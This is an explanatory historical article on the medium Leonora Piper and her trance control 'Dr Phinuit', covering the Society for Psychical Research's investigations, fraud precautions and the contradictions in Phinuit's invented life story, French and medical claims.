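# Mediums' trance controls and the life stories they invented

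## Mediums, sitters and trance controls

A trance control was a personality that spoke or wrote through an unconscious medium and claimed to be a dead person. Controls were a familiar part of spiritualism, a movement based on the belief that the living could talk with the dead. It began in 1848 near Hydesville, New York, where two girls, Margaretta and Katie Fox, seemed to converse with a ghost that answered in raps. In 1851 three doctors concluded that the sisters made the raps by cracking their knee joints, but this made little difference to the movement. According to American Heritage's *The Medium Had The Message*, New York City had more than a hundred mediums within three years of the first raps. In 1882 a group of scholars and scientists founded the Society for Psychical Research (SPR) in London to investigate such claims, and its *Proceedings* contain most of the detailed records of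 what controls said.

A medium is a person who serves, or seems to serve, as a mouthpiece for the dead. A session with a medium is a sitting, and the visitor is the sitter. The control speaks through the entranced medium and manages the sitting. It passes on messages from a communicator, a dead person who is usually a relative or friend of the sitter. Occasionally a communicator takes the control's place and speaks directly. An investigator could use these words without believing in spirits. Frederic Myers, a classical scholar and one of the society's founders, included "control" in the glossary of his last book, *Human Personality and Its Survival of Bodily Death* (Myers, 1903), but warned that the messages might come only from the medium's own mind, working at a "subliminal" level, below awareness. Those who took that view often called the control a secondary personality, meaning a distinct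 way of speaking and behaving that exists alongside a person's usual one, often without the waking self knowing of it.

### A sitting around 1890

Investigators watched Leonora Piper of Boston longer than any other medium. *Mrs. Piper & the Society for Psychical Research* (Sage, 1904) quotes a description by the French physiologist Charles Richet, who sat with her at Cambridge. Piper took someone's hand and waited in silence and half-darkness for five to fifteen minutes. She then had slight convulsions, which ended in something like a mild epileptic fit. She lay in a stupor for a minute or two, breathing heavily, and then burst into speech in a loud masculine voice. She now spoke as "Dr Phinuit", who said he was a dead French physician. Piper compared the onset of the trance to breathing ether. She said she felt a cold breeze, and the people and furniture around her seemed to shrink until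 they disappeared.

Phinuit usually talked for about an hour. He named the sitter's relatives, living and dead, and described their looks, tempers and ailments. He diagnosed illnesses and made predictions, most of which failed. He liked to have an object that belonged to the person under discussion, such as a letter, a chain or a lock of hair. The physicist Oliver Lodge, who studied Piper in Liverpool, noticed that Phinuit generally acted as a reporter for the dead, speaking sometimes in the third person and sometimes in the first. He rarely gave way to a communicator, but when he did, the voice and manner changed again. Lodge (1909), in *The Survival of Man*, found these speeches "cheaper" than he would have expected from the people concerned. The best material often came in the first few minutes, and vague remarks and repetition filled the rest. As the trance ended, Piper began to moan,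 then woke with no memory of what had happened.

Investigators tested whether the trance was real. Richard Hodgson, who spent longer on the case than anyone else, had Piper inhale strong ammonia and put a spoonful of salt in her mouth, and she showed no discomfort. Lodge pushed a needle into her hand without warning, and she did not flinch. According to Sage, Hodgson once held a lighted match to her arm and asked Phinuit whether he felt it. Phinuit said he did, a little, and took it for something cold. Even a doctor who thought poorly of Phinuit's performance found the trance natural. But Piper's dulled senses were not evidence of who or what was directing the talk.

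### Leonora Piper and her investigators

Piper (1859–1950) came from Nashua, New Hampshire, and in 1881 married William Piper, who worked in a large Boston store. Psi Encyclopedia's *Leonora Piper*, a sympathetic account from the SPR, traces her mediumship to June 1884, when she consulted a blind medium named J. R. Cocke about a persistent ailment. On her second visit Cocke laid his hands on her head and she lost consciousness. Still entranced, she walked to a table, wrote a message and handed it to another client, a judge named Frost, who believed it came from his dead son. Friends and then strangers began to ask her for sittings. At first several controls appeared in her trances, but Phinuit soon became almost the only one.

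William James, the Harvard psychologist and philosopher, heard of Piper in 1885 from his wife's family. His mother-in-law, Mrs Gibbens, had visited her out of curiosity and heard many correct family names. His sister-in-law went the next day with a letter in Italian, and Phinuit described the writer's circumstances. James acted sceptical in front of the women, then went himself with his wife, giving no name. The names came slowly and in pieces. "Gibbens" was first "Niblin" and then "Giblin", and Herman, the Jameses' child who had died the year before, was "Herrin". James thought the accompanying facts left no doubt about who was meant. He had twelve sittings and arranged for others to attend. Twelve of these people heard only trivial talk and names they did not know, while fifteen received information that James believed Piper could not have acquired normally. He kept no full notes, so later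 readers cannot check how he sorted these results.

Hodgson took over in 1887. He had taught law and philosophy in England and made his name by exposing frauds, among them Helena Blavatsky, the founder of Theosophy. He arranged about three sittings a week and kept Piper under almost continuous observation until he died in 1905. At his urging, the SPR brought her to England from November 1889 to early February 1890, where Myers, Lodge and the scholar Walter Leaf sat with her in Cambridge, Liverpool and London. Lodge had twenty-two sittings in his house. During the 1890s, writing largely replaced speech in her trances, other controls replaced Phinuit, and Hodgson, after years of doubt, came to believe that the dead were communicating.

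### Precautions against fraud

A medium who wanted to cheat could look up her sitters beforehand. Hodgson therefore hired private detectives to follow Piper and her husband for some weeks and check whether William Piper asked questions about likely sitters, or whether letters from informants reached the house. The detectives found nothing. Hodgson also brought sitters under false names, which would have made it hard for Piper to use research on an expected visitor.

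Piper was a stranger in England, which was a further safeguard. Her hosts examined her letters, about three a week, and searched her luggage for directories and biographies but found none. They made sure that their servants had no connection with her and tried not to gossip in front of her. Sitters still used false names. Gerald Rendall, the principal of University College, Liverpool, came as "Mr Roberts", and the economist E. C. K. Gonner came as "Mr McCunn", the name of a colleague. A medium working from notes on the college staff might therefore have described McCunn's family instead of Gonner's.

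Lodge's precautions had gaps. By his own account, he hid the albums and family Bibles the morning after Piper arrived, later than he had intended, and she did look at one or two photographs. American Heritage instead says he locked away photographs and papers before she reached his house. Lodge thought it safest to assume that she might have seen everything in the house, and he put no weight on what Phinuit told him about his own close relatives. One evening, a servant announced a couple by their real name as they came in.

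In 1890, Myers summed up the investigators' position, arguing that even a skilled detective could not have discovered many of Phinuit's facts, and that others would have taken more time and money than Piper could have spent. He added that nothing in her conduct suggested trickery.

### What Piper seemed to know

A medium without a spy can still fish, drawing information from a sitter with vague statements and questions. Lodge accepted that Phinuit did this. A control who holds the sitter's hand can learn from a grunt, a hesitation or a twitch of the fingers, and can present the result a little later as a discovery. Leaf complained that Phinuit always had a guess or an ambiguity ready to cover his ignorance. James observed that if a sitter supplied a name Phinuit was stuck on, Phinuit would go on to say much more, a lot of it convincing. James concluded that it was a mistake to withhold help,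 but a sceptic would conclude from the same observation that sitters should withhold it.

One pair of sittings illustrates the kind of evidence in dispute. On 23 December 1889 Lodge introduced a Liverpool physician, Dr C., as "Dr Jones". Dr C. said almost nothing, and grunted assent to wrong statements as readily as to right ones. Phinuit told him that he had nearly been lost on the water (he had had a dangerous yachting accident that summer), that he drank hot water for indigestion, that an aunt had died of cancer, and that he had four children, including a favourite girl, "a little daisy". Dr C.'s favourite daughter was named Daisy. Phinuit described her as lame, although she was deaf, but Phinuit corrected the mistake that evening, when Dr C. returned with his wife.

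Lodge thought this evidence as good as any could be, but Dr C. found that the misses seemed to balance the hits, and put the result down to some thought-reading and "a large amount of skilful guessing". Lodge answered that the misses were fewer, and that chance would have produced far more of them. Neither man had a rule for counting hits and misses. "Daisy" came first as an endearment and only later as a name. In the evening Phinuit also gave the children's names as Eddie, Willie, Fannie or Annie, and Harry, all wrong. He said that somebody around the couple was lame and somebody hard of hearing, which is likely to be true of a large family. He also credited the deaf girl with a talent for music, which Lodge left among the correct statements.

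Lodge's strongest cases were those in which nobody in the room knew the answer. He wrote to his uncle Robert and obtained a gold watch that had belonged to Robert's twin, who had died some twenty years before. Given the watch, Phinuit said it had belonged to an uncle and, after some false starts, correctly named him as "Uncle Jerry". Jerry then recalled, through Phinuit, a snakeskin he had owned as a boy, a narrow escape from drowning in a creek, and the killing of a cat in a place called Smith's Field. Lodge knew of none of this. Robert remembered only the snakeskin, but a third brother, Frank, confirmed the rest. The correct name of the field is harder to attribute to luck than the accident in the creek, which was a common kind of boyhood mishap. Lodge sent a man to the village where Jerry had lived to see whether an inquirer could have learned the stories there, or had tried to, but the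 man found nothing.

A less impressive case is the letter that Lodge believed Piper had read without using her eyes. She held some wrappings, with the letter among them, to the top of her head, and Phinuit asked about "Poole, Toodle, Poodle". The letter contained the word "Cook", written so that it looked like "Poole". Lodge was sure that she had not inspected the sheet, but someone who had glimpsed it would be expected to make a mistake based on the shape of the handwriting. The error also fits Lodge's theory of thought-transference, because he had read the letter in a hurry himself.

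Most of the doubters within the Society for Psychical Research stopped short of a wholly ordinary explanation, according to the summaries in *Mental Mediumship and Cross Correspondences*, a catalogue of the society's papers. The writer Andrew Lang suspected that Piper read the muscles of the hand she held, but he preferred telepathy as an explanation. Hereward Carrington proposed telepathy between the sitter and the medium's secondary personality, helped by chance and fishing for information. Frank Podmore, the society's most persistent sceptic, at first saw few opportunities for fraud in Piper's case. A few years later he argued that telepathy or ordinary intuition would account for her successes, and that nobody had ruled out cheating.

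Telepathy was a weak alternative explanation. Lodge admitted that no experiment had ever shown the kind his theory required, in which the medium picks up facts that the sitter is not thinking about. James had tested Piper with card-guessing while she was awake, under hypnosis and, twice, in the medium-trance, and found no clear sign of thought-transference. Without telepathy, a sceptic can still appeal to fishing, chance and information that reached Piper by ordinary routes, perhaps without her noticing. These could explain much of Dr C.'s sittings, but in the Uncle Jerry case they require a leak that Lodge looked for and did not find. This is a difficulty for the sceptic, though it falls well short of proving that Piper had unusual powers.

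### Three kinds of statement

That dispute concerns what controls said about their sitters. Controls also talked about themselves and how they got their knowledge, and a critic has to test each kind of claim differently.

Judging whether a statement about a sitter is true depends partly on the sitter, who decides, for example, that "Niblin" means Gibbens. Even a clear success does not show how the control learned the fact. Statements about the source of the knowledge are harder to check, because no outsider can inspect the source. Phinuit said that he remembered the spirits' messages for a few minutes after "entering into the medium" and then grew confused. Later communicators told Hodgson that Piper's body held a store of energy, which they saw as "a light", and that contact with it bewildered them. Such accounts conveniently excuse mistakes, and nobody could say what observation would count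 against them.

A control's self-history is what it says about its own name, birth, work, family and death. These claims do not involve the sitter's family, so the control has less to fish for. A physician who trained at a named school and died in a named decade ought to appear in registers. He ought also to have kept some of his skills, which an investigator can test during the sitting by speaking to him in his own language or asking about his trade. Lodge was not much interested in these histories. He pointed out that nobody could prove that a Dr Phinuit had never lived, and that if one had, Piper might have deliberately modelled her impersonation on him. Failing to find a control's name in the records is therefore weaker evidence against him than finding that he lacks the skills he should have.

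A false self-history may be a lie, which requires a speaker who knows the truth and means to mislead, or a confabulation, a psychiatric term for a false account given confidently and without intent to deceive. Either a medium or her control could be lying. Lodge distinguished trickery by Mrs Piper, which he rejected, from fishing for information by her control, Dr Phinuit, which he had seen for himself. An honest medium might have a control that lied, or one that believed its own inventions. Detectives and luggage searches could provide evidence only about the waking woman. The control's intentions and beliefs have to be inferred from its talk, and a confident falsehood reads the same in a stenographer's notes whether or not the speaker believed it.

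Piper could not settle the matter either. In October 1901 the *New York Herald* printed an article, advertised beforehand as a "confession", in which she said that she did not believe the dead had spoken through her and that telepathy seemed more likely. Within days she told the *Boston Advertiser* that she had not said this, and that she did not know whether spirits had controlled her.

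## The life story told by Phinuit, 1884–1892

Leonora Piper acquired her French doctor soon after meeting another medium who already had one. J. R. Cocke, the blind medium she consulted in 1884, gave medical advice and said he could bring out hidden mediumship in others. His own control was a dead French physician, whom Sage names as Albert G. Finnett and places in the old school of Dr Sangrado, the blood-letting quack in the novel *Gil Blas*. Cocke called Finnett an old barber-surgeon, and Finnett described himself as "nobody particular". *Dr Phinuit*, a sketch on survivalafterdeath.info that is sympathetic to mediums, gives the name as "Finny". "Finnett" and "Phinuit" sound much alike when an English speaker says them.

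On her second visit to Cocke, Piper saw a flood of light, unfamiliar faces and a hand fluttering in front of her just before she lost consciousness. When she woke, people told her that a young Indian girl named "Chlorine" had taken control of her. Once her friends began to arrange sittings, more controls followed, claiming to be the actress Sarah Siddons, Johann Sebastian Bach, the poet Longfellow, the millionaire Commodore Vanderbilt and an Italian girl named Loretta Ponchini.

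Phinuit was at first only one of these controls. He diagnosed illnesses, gave medical advice and considered everything else beneath him. One evening "Bach" announced that he and his companions would concentrate their power on Phinuit and make him the principal control. From then on Phinuit was almost the only control to appear in Piper's trances, and he began to talk about any subject a sitter raised.

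These early months are poorly documented. Neither James nor Hodgson had yet begun studying Piper, so the stories of "Chlorine" and "Bach" must depend largely on what she and her friends remembered.

Still, Piper's control appeared soon after her visits to Cocke, and he was a French doctor with nearly the same name as Cocke's control, Finnett. A spiritualist might say that one spirit had moved from Cocke to Piper, or was using them both, and survivalafterdeath.info leaves that question open. But Sage believed that Finnett had stayed with Cocke, which would rule out a simple move. Hodgson asked Phinuit several times about a connection, and Phinuit said that he did not know what Hodgson meant and that Piper's was the first human body he had ever used. If he was telling the truth, two French doctors with almost the same name had attached themselves to two mediums who knew each other. It is simpler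 to suppose that Piper had modelled her control on Cocke's without realising it.

### What he told his listeners

Phinuit talked about his life to at least three people. One was an American doctor, known only as C. F. W., who had a sitting on 17 May 1889. Another was Professor Alfred Lodge, Oliver Lodge's brother, who questioned him in England that December. (survivalafterdeath.info names Oliver as the listener, but Sage, whose English edition had its references checked against the society's *Proceedings*, names Alfred.) The third was Hodgson, whose 1892 report covers sittings in Boston from 1887 to 1891. Sage does not date Hodgson's conversations about Phinuit's past, so they may have come before or after the other two.

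Phinuit gave his fullest account to Alfred Lodge. He described his parentage, education, marriage and last illness, then told Lodge to look for people who had known him, including a Dr Clinton Perry and a woman named Carey, whom he had taken pity on in hospital. "Find him at Dupuytren," Phinuit said, "and this woman at the Hôtel Dieu." The Hôtel-Dieu is an old Paris hospital, and Guillaume Dupuytren was its most famous surgeon. Phinuit used the surgeon's name as an address, and added that there was a Dupuytren street, "a great street for doctors". By his own reckoning he had been dead for at least thirty years, so a patient from his time was unlikely to still be in the hospital. Many of the names in his story, including Carey, Clinton Perry and that of his wife, Mary Latimer, were also oddly English for a man who called himself a Southern French gentleman. Sage thought he sounded like an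 Englishman or American who knew very little about France and was trying to pass as French in front of his own countrymen.

Phinuit asked Hodgson whether he knew where the "Hospital of God" was, and Hodgson told him it was in Paris. Phinuit then asked whether he remembered "old Dyruputia". The next remark in Sage's text, that this man was head of the hospital and had a street named for him, reads like Hodgson's answer. If so, Phinuit was fishing for details of his own life, and he may have repeated them to later sitters.

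C. F. W., a doctor himself, may also have helped Phinuit unintentionally. He asked which doctors had been prominent in Paris in Phinuit's time. Phinuit named Bouvier and Dupuytren and said that Dupuytren had died before him. C. F. W. then asked whether he had any relatives living in Marseilles, and Phinuit replied that a brother had died there two or three years earlier. Either Phinuit had already claimed a connection with Marseilles, or the question suggested the city to him seven months before he told Alfred Lodge that he was born there.

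The three accounts, as Sage reports them, compare as follows.

| | C. F. W., 17 May 1889 | Alfred Lodge, December 1889 | Hodgson, between 1887 and 1891 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Dr Phinuit | John Phinuit Schlevelle (or Clavelle) | Jean Phinuit Scliville; later John Scliville, then Jean Alaen Scliville |
| Birthplace | Not mentioned, but a brother had died at Marseilles | Marseilles | Not mentioned |
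| Training | Not mentioned | Metz, with a degree at thirty | A Paris college called "Merciana" or "Meerschaum"; also "Metz in Germany" |
| Wife | Not mentioned | Mary Latimer; he married at thirty-five | Marie Latimer, who married at thirty and died at fifty |
| Josephine | Not mentioned | His sister | His wife's sister, and his sweetheart before he married |
| Travels | Not mentioned | Australia and Switzerland | London, Belgium and many other places |
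| Death | Twenty or thirty years earlier | At seventy, of leprosy, thirty to thirty-five years earlier | About 1860, after his health broke down |

Some of these differences matter little. As survivalafterdeath.info points out, John and Jean are the same name, and so are Mary and Marie. The surname varies, but the listeners were spelling an unfamiliar word by ear, and "Schlevelle (or Clavelle)" suggests that the note-taker in England was unsure what he had heard. A well-travelled man might mention Australia to one person and Belgium to another. He might also have studied in both Metz and Paris, although a graduate would normally remember the name of his college, and "meerschaum", a mineral used to make tobacco pipes, is an unlikely name for one.

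The accounts of Josephine are harder to reconcile. Phinuit told Alfred Lodge that she was his sister. In Hodgson's version she was his wife's sister, and he had courted her first. "I went back on her," he explained, "and married Marie after all." Mishearing cannot explain the difference. It seems more likely that Phinuit remembered the name but had forgotten, or never settled, whose it was than that he had known two Josephines and mentioned a different one to each listener.

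### The dates

Phinuit could not tell Hodgson when he was born or when he died. According to Sage, the birth year of 1790 and death year of 1860 come from comparing other things Phinuit said. The website survivalafterdeath.info says he told Hodgson that he died at seventy, "about" 1860, which also puts his birth around 1790.

The other two accounts imply approximate dates for his birth and death. In December 1889 he told Alfred Lodge that he had been "in spirit" for thirty to thirty-five years, which puts his death between 1854 and 1859. He said he was seventy when he died, so he would have been born between 1784 and 1789. He told C. F. W. that he had died twenty or thirty years before May 1889, or between 1859 and 1869. If he was also seventy in this account, he would have been born between 1789 and 1799.

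The ranges Phinuit gave Lodge and C. F. W. overlap only in 1859, and the date worked out from Hodgson's sittings is one year later. Phinuit added "I think" to the figure he gave Lodge, and the dates agree fairly well for a man who was estimating.

His other figures also fit together. If he was born in 1790, he would have taken his degree in 1820 and married in 1825. Marie, who was thirty at the wedding, would have died in 1845 and left him a widower for fifteen years. The brother in Marseilles would have died in 1886 or 1887, and even if he was ten years younger than Phinuit he would have been about eighty-six, which is old but possible. These figures come from separate conversations, but a speaker would not have needed to remember much to produce them. Most of the agreement follows from two details, that he died at seventy and that he had been dead for about thirty years.

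"Metz in Germany" is harder to reconcile with Phinuit's story. Metz was French throughout the lifetime he claimed, and Germany annexed it in 1871, more than ten years after his supposed death. Piper was a child then, and would have seen it on maps as German for all of her adult life. An American of the 1880s might easily place Metz in Germany. A Frenchman recalling his student days there would be unlikely to, even if, as a spirit who talked to the living every week, he had heard that the border had moved.

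### From Phinuit to Scliville

Phinuit told Alfred Lodge that whatever his full name was, people had "always" called him Dr Phinuit. But when Hodgson kept teasing him about the name, Phinuit eventually said that it was not his. He said that Cocke had insisted on it at a sitting, and that he had let Cocke have his way because "one name is as good to me as another". His real name, he said, was Dr John Scliville. On reflection, he thought that he had once had another name between "John" and "Scliville". At a later sitting he announced that he had remembered it, and that he was Jean Alaen Scliville.

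In the earlier versions, "Phinuit" had been the middle name. After disowning it, Phinuit noticed the gap and filled it with "Alaen". Sage remarked drily that this name was unmistakably French, and called the whole series "wretched inventions".

This contradiction is more serious than the changes in spelling. If people had called him Phinuit during his life, the name could not have begun with Cocke in 1884. The new story also fits badly with his earlier replies about Cocke, in which he claimed not to understand Hodgson's questions. It does not quite contradict his statement that Piper's was the first body he had used, because Cocke could have given him the name while visiting Piper for a sitting.

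Phinuit's claim that his name came from Cocke, whose own control had a very similar one, fits the idea that Piper's control was a copy of Cocke's better than anything else he said about himself. Myers also attributed the name to a suggestion made at an early sitting. But Phinuit's word is poor evidence even here, because Hodgson had made his doubts plain and Phinuit tended to give questioners what they seemed to want. He had also adopted an excuse that Hodgson suggested for his lack of French, and repeated it to someone else a few days later. He may have blamed Cocke only because Hodgson had mentioned Cocke so often.

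Sage wrote that Phinuit ended by "admitting, or believing" that the name was wrong, and could not say which. If Phinuit was admitting it, he had known the truth all along and had lied to Alfred Lodge. If he had come to believe it, he was confabulating, and Hodgson's teasing had helped create the new belief. Sage says elsewhere that Phinuit seemed at times to tell deliberate falsehoods, but the recorded words fit either reading.

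### The missing "n"

Phinuit sometimes agreed to sign his name. Until 1887 he spelled it "Phinnuit". Hodgson, who began his sittings that year, got into the habit of writing "Phinuit" and passed this spelling on to his friends. Piper often saw it on paper when she was awake. In the first half of 1888 Phinuit began to sign it that way too. Hodgson discovered the change only later, when he reviewed his notes, and he blamed himself for it.

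This evidence is valuable partly because nobody had planned it as an experiment. Hodgson could hardly have nudged Phinuit towards the result, since he had not noticed that anything was happening. The most likely explanation is that something Piper had seen while awake affected what Phinuit wrote in the trance, even though she remembered nothing of the trance when she woke. Sage thought Phinuit might be a separate being, partly because Phinuit and Piper did not have the same information, but in this instance they apparently shared information about Phinuit's own name.

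A believer could answer that Phinuit was writing with Piper's hand, and that her spelling habits affected his signature. Dr Phinuit could then have been real, but anything he wrote about himself could also have come from Piper, so his signature was no evidence of who he was. He also did not object when his signature changed, though a man who had used the name for seventy years might be expected to.

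### What stayed the same

Phinuit's manner changed much less than his biography. Sitters over several years heard the same deep male voice. J. Rogers Rich, an artist who sat with Piper in September 1888, called it "rather husky". Richet heard a mixture of French, American dialect and what he called "negro patois", and Sage compared the French accent to one from a music hall. Phinuit was fond of jokes and nicknames. He called Oliver Lodge "Captain" after some talk of a sea captain at their first sitting in Liverpool, and after struggling to produce the name Theodora, he turned it into "Theosophy". He could be kind, and once sang a grieving mother the song her child had sung during the child's last illness. He was also vain about his successes and hated to admit that he did not know something.

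Phinuit never gave up his claim to be a dead doctor. "Many people think I am the medium," he told C. F. W. "That is all bosh." Investigators tried many times to persuade him that he was not a spirit, and he answered with jokes.

Another of Piper's trance personalities vouched for Phinuit. In December 1889 a speaker who claimed to be Edmund Gurney, a founder of the Society for Psychical Research who had died the year before, assured Oliver Lodge that Phinuit was "not all one would wish, but he is all right". In another sitting "Gurney" called him eccentric but good-hearted, and said that he picked up his vulgar phrases from the strange people he met through the medium. He added that a more refined man could not do such work. This was a convenient defence of Phinuit's manners, but it was not independent, because it also came from Piper in trance. It dealt only with Phinuit's present job, and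 in the record of that conversation "Gurney" says nothing about Marseilles, Metz or Marie.

A poor memory does not easily explain why the life story kept changing. James wrote of the "extraordinary tenacity and minuteness" of Phinuit's memory. He was amazed that Phinuit could keep track of the facts and fancies he had given to each of Piper's hundreds of visitors, many of whom had come only once. survivalafterdeath.info notes that other supposed spirits complained of losing their sense of time. Such a loss might explain Phinuit's vagueness about dates, but not his confusion about who Josephine was.

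Before she died in July 1886, Hannah Wild left a sealed letter with her sister, Mrs Blodgett, and promised to reveal its contents through a medium if she could. James sent Piper a glove and a hat lining that had been Wild's, and Piper's father-in-law acted as the sitter. Over several sittings, Phinuit produced a letter that filled six manuscript pages. It mentioned jewels in a trunk in the attic, and a table-cover that Hannah had worked and wanted to leave to "sister Ellen, John's wife". Mrs Blodgett replied that Hannah had left no trunk and had never lived in a house with an attic. Their brother John had died at five, and there was no Ellen in the family. Phinuit had found Hannah's name, which the investigators had carefully hidden from him, but according to Sage everything else was wrong. James opened the real letter and found it completely different.

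Mrs Blodgett went to Piper herself in May 1888, without giving her name, and Phinuit did much better. By her own account, he was right about the things she had in mind and either wrong or silent about things she did not know. Whatever the explanation, he did worst when nobody present could supply or correct the details, and he then filled the gaps with homely particulars. No sitter knew anything about Phinuit's own life either, and he described his sister and his wife in much the same way as he had described Hannah's trunk and table-cover.

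This may also help to answer Sage's question of why nobody could remove Phinuit's claim to be a spirit if it was only a suggestion that Piper had somehow planted in her secondary personality. Phinuit gave way easily on his surname, which made no difference to a sitting. But people came to Piper to hear from the dead, and he could hardly serve as their go-between if he admitted to being part of the medium. The parts of the character that he used in every sitting, such as the bluff French doctor's manner, stayed fixed, while those he was seldom asked about, such as his family, changed from one listener to the next.

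The investigators drew different conclusions about Phinuit. According to the catalogue of the Society for Psychical Research, Leaf decided in 1890 that Phinuit was a figment of Piper's consciousness, with a strong but incomplete power to read sitters' minds. Hodgson also first treated him as a secondary personality. In 1892, after hearing Phinuit change his name at least twice, Hodgson wrote that the evidence fell far short of proving contact with the dead, but that the better he knew Phinuit, the less sure he was of his original view.

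## How investigators checked Phinuit's story

Investigators could check Phinuit's life story against French records and test his French and his medical knowledge during sittings, but nobody did all this systematically. Hodgson was mainly interested in what Phinuit knew about his sitters. Hodgson's 1892 report is 168 pages long, and about four of those pages cover Phinuit's account of himself, according to the contents list in the *Web Guide to The Proceedings of the Society for Psychical Research*.

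### The search for records

Later writers often repeat that somebody looked for Phinuit in France and failed to find him. The encyclopedia.com entry *Phinuit* says that a search of the Metz archives found no trace of him. *Spirit Controls*, on survivalafterdeath.info, also mentions that nobody could find a record of his name. Neither page gives the searcher's name, the date of the search or the registers consulted.

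Sage based his chapter on Phinuit largely on Hodgson's report. He describes the tests of Phinuit's French and medicine but mentions no search for records of him, in Metz or anywhere else, although a failed search would have supported his view that the life story was invented. The summary of Hodgson's report in the Society for Psychical Research's catalogue doesn't mention one either. Somebody may well have made inquiries, but "no trace" cannot count as a result without the searcher's name, a date or a list of what they read.

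Searching Metz would have made some sense, because Phinuit told Hodgson that he had practised there for a long time, and from 1803 French law required doctors to register their diplomas with the local authorities. But Metz was a poor place to look for his degree, since it had a military teaching hospital but no medical faculty. In 1820, when he would have qualified, only the faculties at Paris, Montpellier and Strasbourg could award a doctorate in medicine. Candidates had to print a thesis, so the theses of those three faculties would have been the best place to start.

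The searcher would also have needed to know which name to look for. Phinuit had given his surname as Schlevelle (or Clavelle) and as Scliville, and had disowned "Phinuit". A search for one of these names would have proved little about the others. Finding a match would have been much more informative than finding none, because a Dr Scliville in the Paris theses, with a wife named Latimer and a sister or sister-in-law named Josephine, would have been very hard to explain as something Piper had picked up in Boston.

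### Dupuytren, "Merciana" and Metz

Phinuit's story did pass one historical check. He told C. F. W., the American doctor, that Guillaume Dupuytren had worked at the Hôtel-Dieu and had died before Phinuit did. Both statements fit the record of Dupuytren, who lived from 1777 to 1835 and became chief surgeon of the Hôtel-Dieu in 1815. A student in Paris shortly before 1820 would certainly have known of him.

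This is still weak evidence. C. F. W. had asked a yes-or-no question, whether Dupuytren was still alive when Phinuit died, and a man who lived to seventy would have outlived most of the doctors who were famous in his youth. Dupuytren was also well known outside France, partly because doctors had named a common deformity of the fingers after him. The "great street for doctors" was only half right, because Paris has a rue Dupuytren beside the old medical school, but it is very short. The other doctor Phinuit named, Bouvier, might have made a better test because he was much less famous. But Bouvier is a common surname, and in the exchange that Sage prints, Phinuit gave no first name or hospital to identify him.

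Phinuit said he had studied medicine at a Paris college called "Merciana" or "Meerschaum", but he was not sure which name was right. Neither matches a medical school in Paris. "Merciana" might be a garbled *médecine*, from the École de Médecine, but that would mean Phinuit could no longer pronounce the name of his own subject.

Phinuit said he had also studied at Metz, which he placed in Germany although it was French throughout his supposed lifetime. He told Alfred Lodge that he had taken his degree there, which is also doubtful because the town had no faculty. A defender could say that he trained at the military hospital and used "degree" loosely. Each explanation of this kind is possible, but Phinuit offered none himself, and a defender needs several to be true at once.

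Sage also noticed that Phinuit's joke about "Theosophy" was odd for a man of his period. Blavatsky founded her Theosophical Society in 1875, some fifteen years after Phinuit's supposed death, and the earlier sect of that name was obscure. Piper evidently knew the word, but a spirit who talked with Bostonians every week could have learned it from them. This anachronism therefore counts for less than the one about Metz, because Phinuit was supposed to have known since his youth which country Metz was in.

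### His French

Phinuit liked to count in French and sometimes got two or three consecutive words more or less right, but according to Sage he could not hold a conversation. Piper did not speak French, but she had once employed a governess for her children who spoke it fluently, so she could have picked up the numbers and a few phrases at home without trying. Phinuit's accent proves even less, since an American can imitate a Frenchman speaking English without knowing any French.

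The witnesses disagreed about how much French Phinuit understood. C. F. W. reported that Phinuit followed everything he said in French, which Piper could not have done when awake. William James, who had gone to school in Geneva and France and spoke French well, reported that Phinuit did not understand his. Both may have described their own sittings accurately. But James reported a plain failure, while C. F. W.'s claim depends on what he said and how Phinuit replied. If he asked simple questions full of names and words that resemble English ones, an attentive listener could have followed him without much French. James Hyslop, a professor of logic at Columbia University who later took over the American investigation, was not hostile to Piper, but he warned in *Dr Hodgson's First Report* that many of the accounts Hodgson printed came from sitters' memories instead of verbatim notes.

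C. F. W. also supplied the best evidence against his own claim. He asked Phinuit whether he had ever prescribed *chiendent*, or *Triticum repens*, the French and old botanical names for couch grass, which the French commonly drank as an infusion. Phinuit seemed very surprised and asked, "What is the English of that?" So he did not understand at least one French word that a French doctor of the early nineteenth century could hardly have avoided.

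Phinuit's reply is also hard to explain by telepathy. C. F. W. presumably knew what couch grass was, so if Phinuit could read minds he might have found the answer there. Phinuit had told C. F. W. that he could no more read his mind than "see through a stone wall". His failure over *chiendent* is consistent with that statement, but if he could not read minds, he would have needed to know French to understand any of C. F. W.'s other French remarks.

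At least two native French speakers sat with Piper. One was the novelist Paul Bourget, whose impressions the Society for Psychical Research printed in its *Journal* for 1895–96. Another was Richet, who heard some French mixed with American dialect in Phinuit's speech. Richet was well placed to recognise French, but what he heard fits everything else sitters reported and does not show that Phinuit could form or understand a French sentence.

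A better test would have been easy to arrange. Someone who knew no French could have read out questions written by a French doctor, who could have marked the replies later. That would have prevented Phinuit from getting the meaning from the reader's face, hand or mind. Sage describes no such experiment, although Hodgson used the same principle when he tested Phinuit with plants.

### His medicine

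Phinuit's diagnoses impressed people much more than his French did. Oliver Lodge wrote in 1890 of their "singular correctness". He thought Phinuit was right as often as an ordinary physician, even though Phinuit did not examine patients in the usual way and sometimes never saw them.

Hodgson recorded several diagnoses that Phinuit made of him. At one of his first sittings, Phinuit told him that he had a slight inflammation inside the nose, which Hodgson said had no outward sign. At another, Hodgson asked about a pain that had already gone. Phinuit first avoided the question by saying that Hodgson was perfectly well, then passed a hand over his left shoulder, put a finger on the correct spot under the shoulder blade and blamed a draught. Another time, Phinuit immediately touched a painful place below Hodgson's chest. He called it indigestion, then changed his mind and said that Hodgson had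 strained a muscle in some unusual exercise. Two days earlier, Hodgson had done some bending exercises for the first time in weeks.

These are good guesses, and the last is more than a good guess, but Phinuit had his hands on the patient in two of the cases. People protect a sore muscle and may stiffen as a hand approaches it. A draught was also a standard explanation for shoulder pain, and nobody could check it afterwards.

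Other diagnoses and forecasts went badly. In the summer of 1886 a woman whom Hodgson called Miss W. sent Piper a lock of hair from a dying friend, "T.", whose illness had defeated his physicians. The diagnosis was worthless, according to the account Hyslop quotes, and T. called the whole business a fraud. At the sitting where Phinuit noticed the inflamed nose, he also told Hodgson, who died at fifty, that he would live to be a hundred. When C. F. W. asked how long he had left, Phinuit counted to eleven on his fingers, in French, which put his death in 1900. Sage did not know whether C. F. W. had died that year.

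In May 1888 Miss W. asked Phinuit about an acquaintance in great pain, whom a group of physicians expected to suffer for years. Phinuit said that they were wrong and that the man would die before the end of the summer. The man died in June. Predicting a very sick man's early death is not extraordinary, and Miss W. does not seem to have kept a list of the forecasts that failed.

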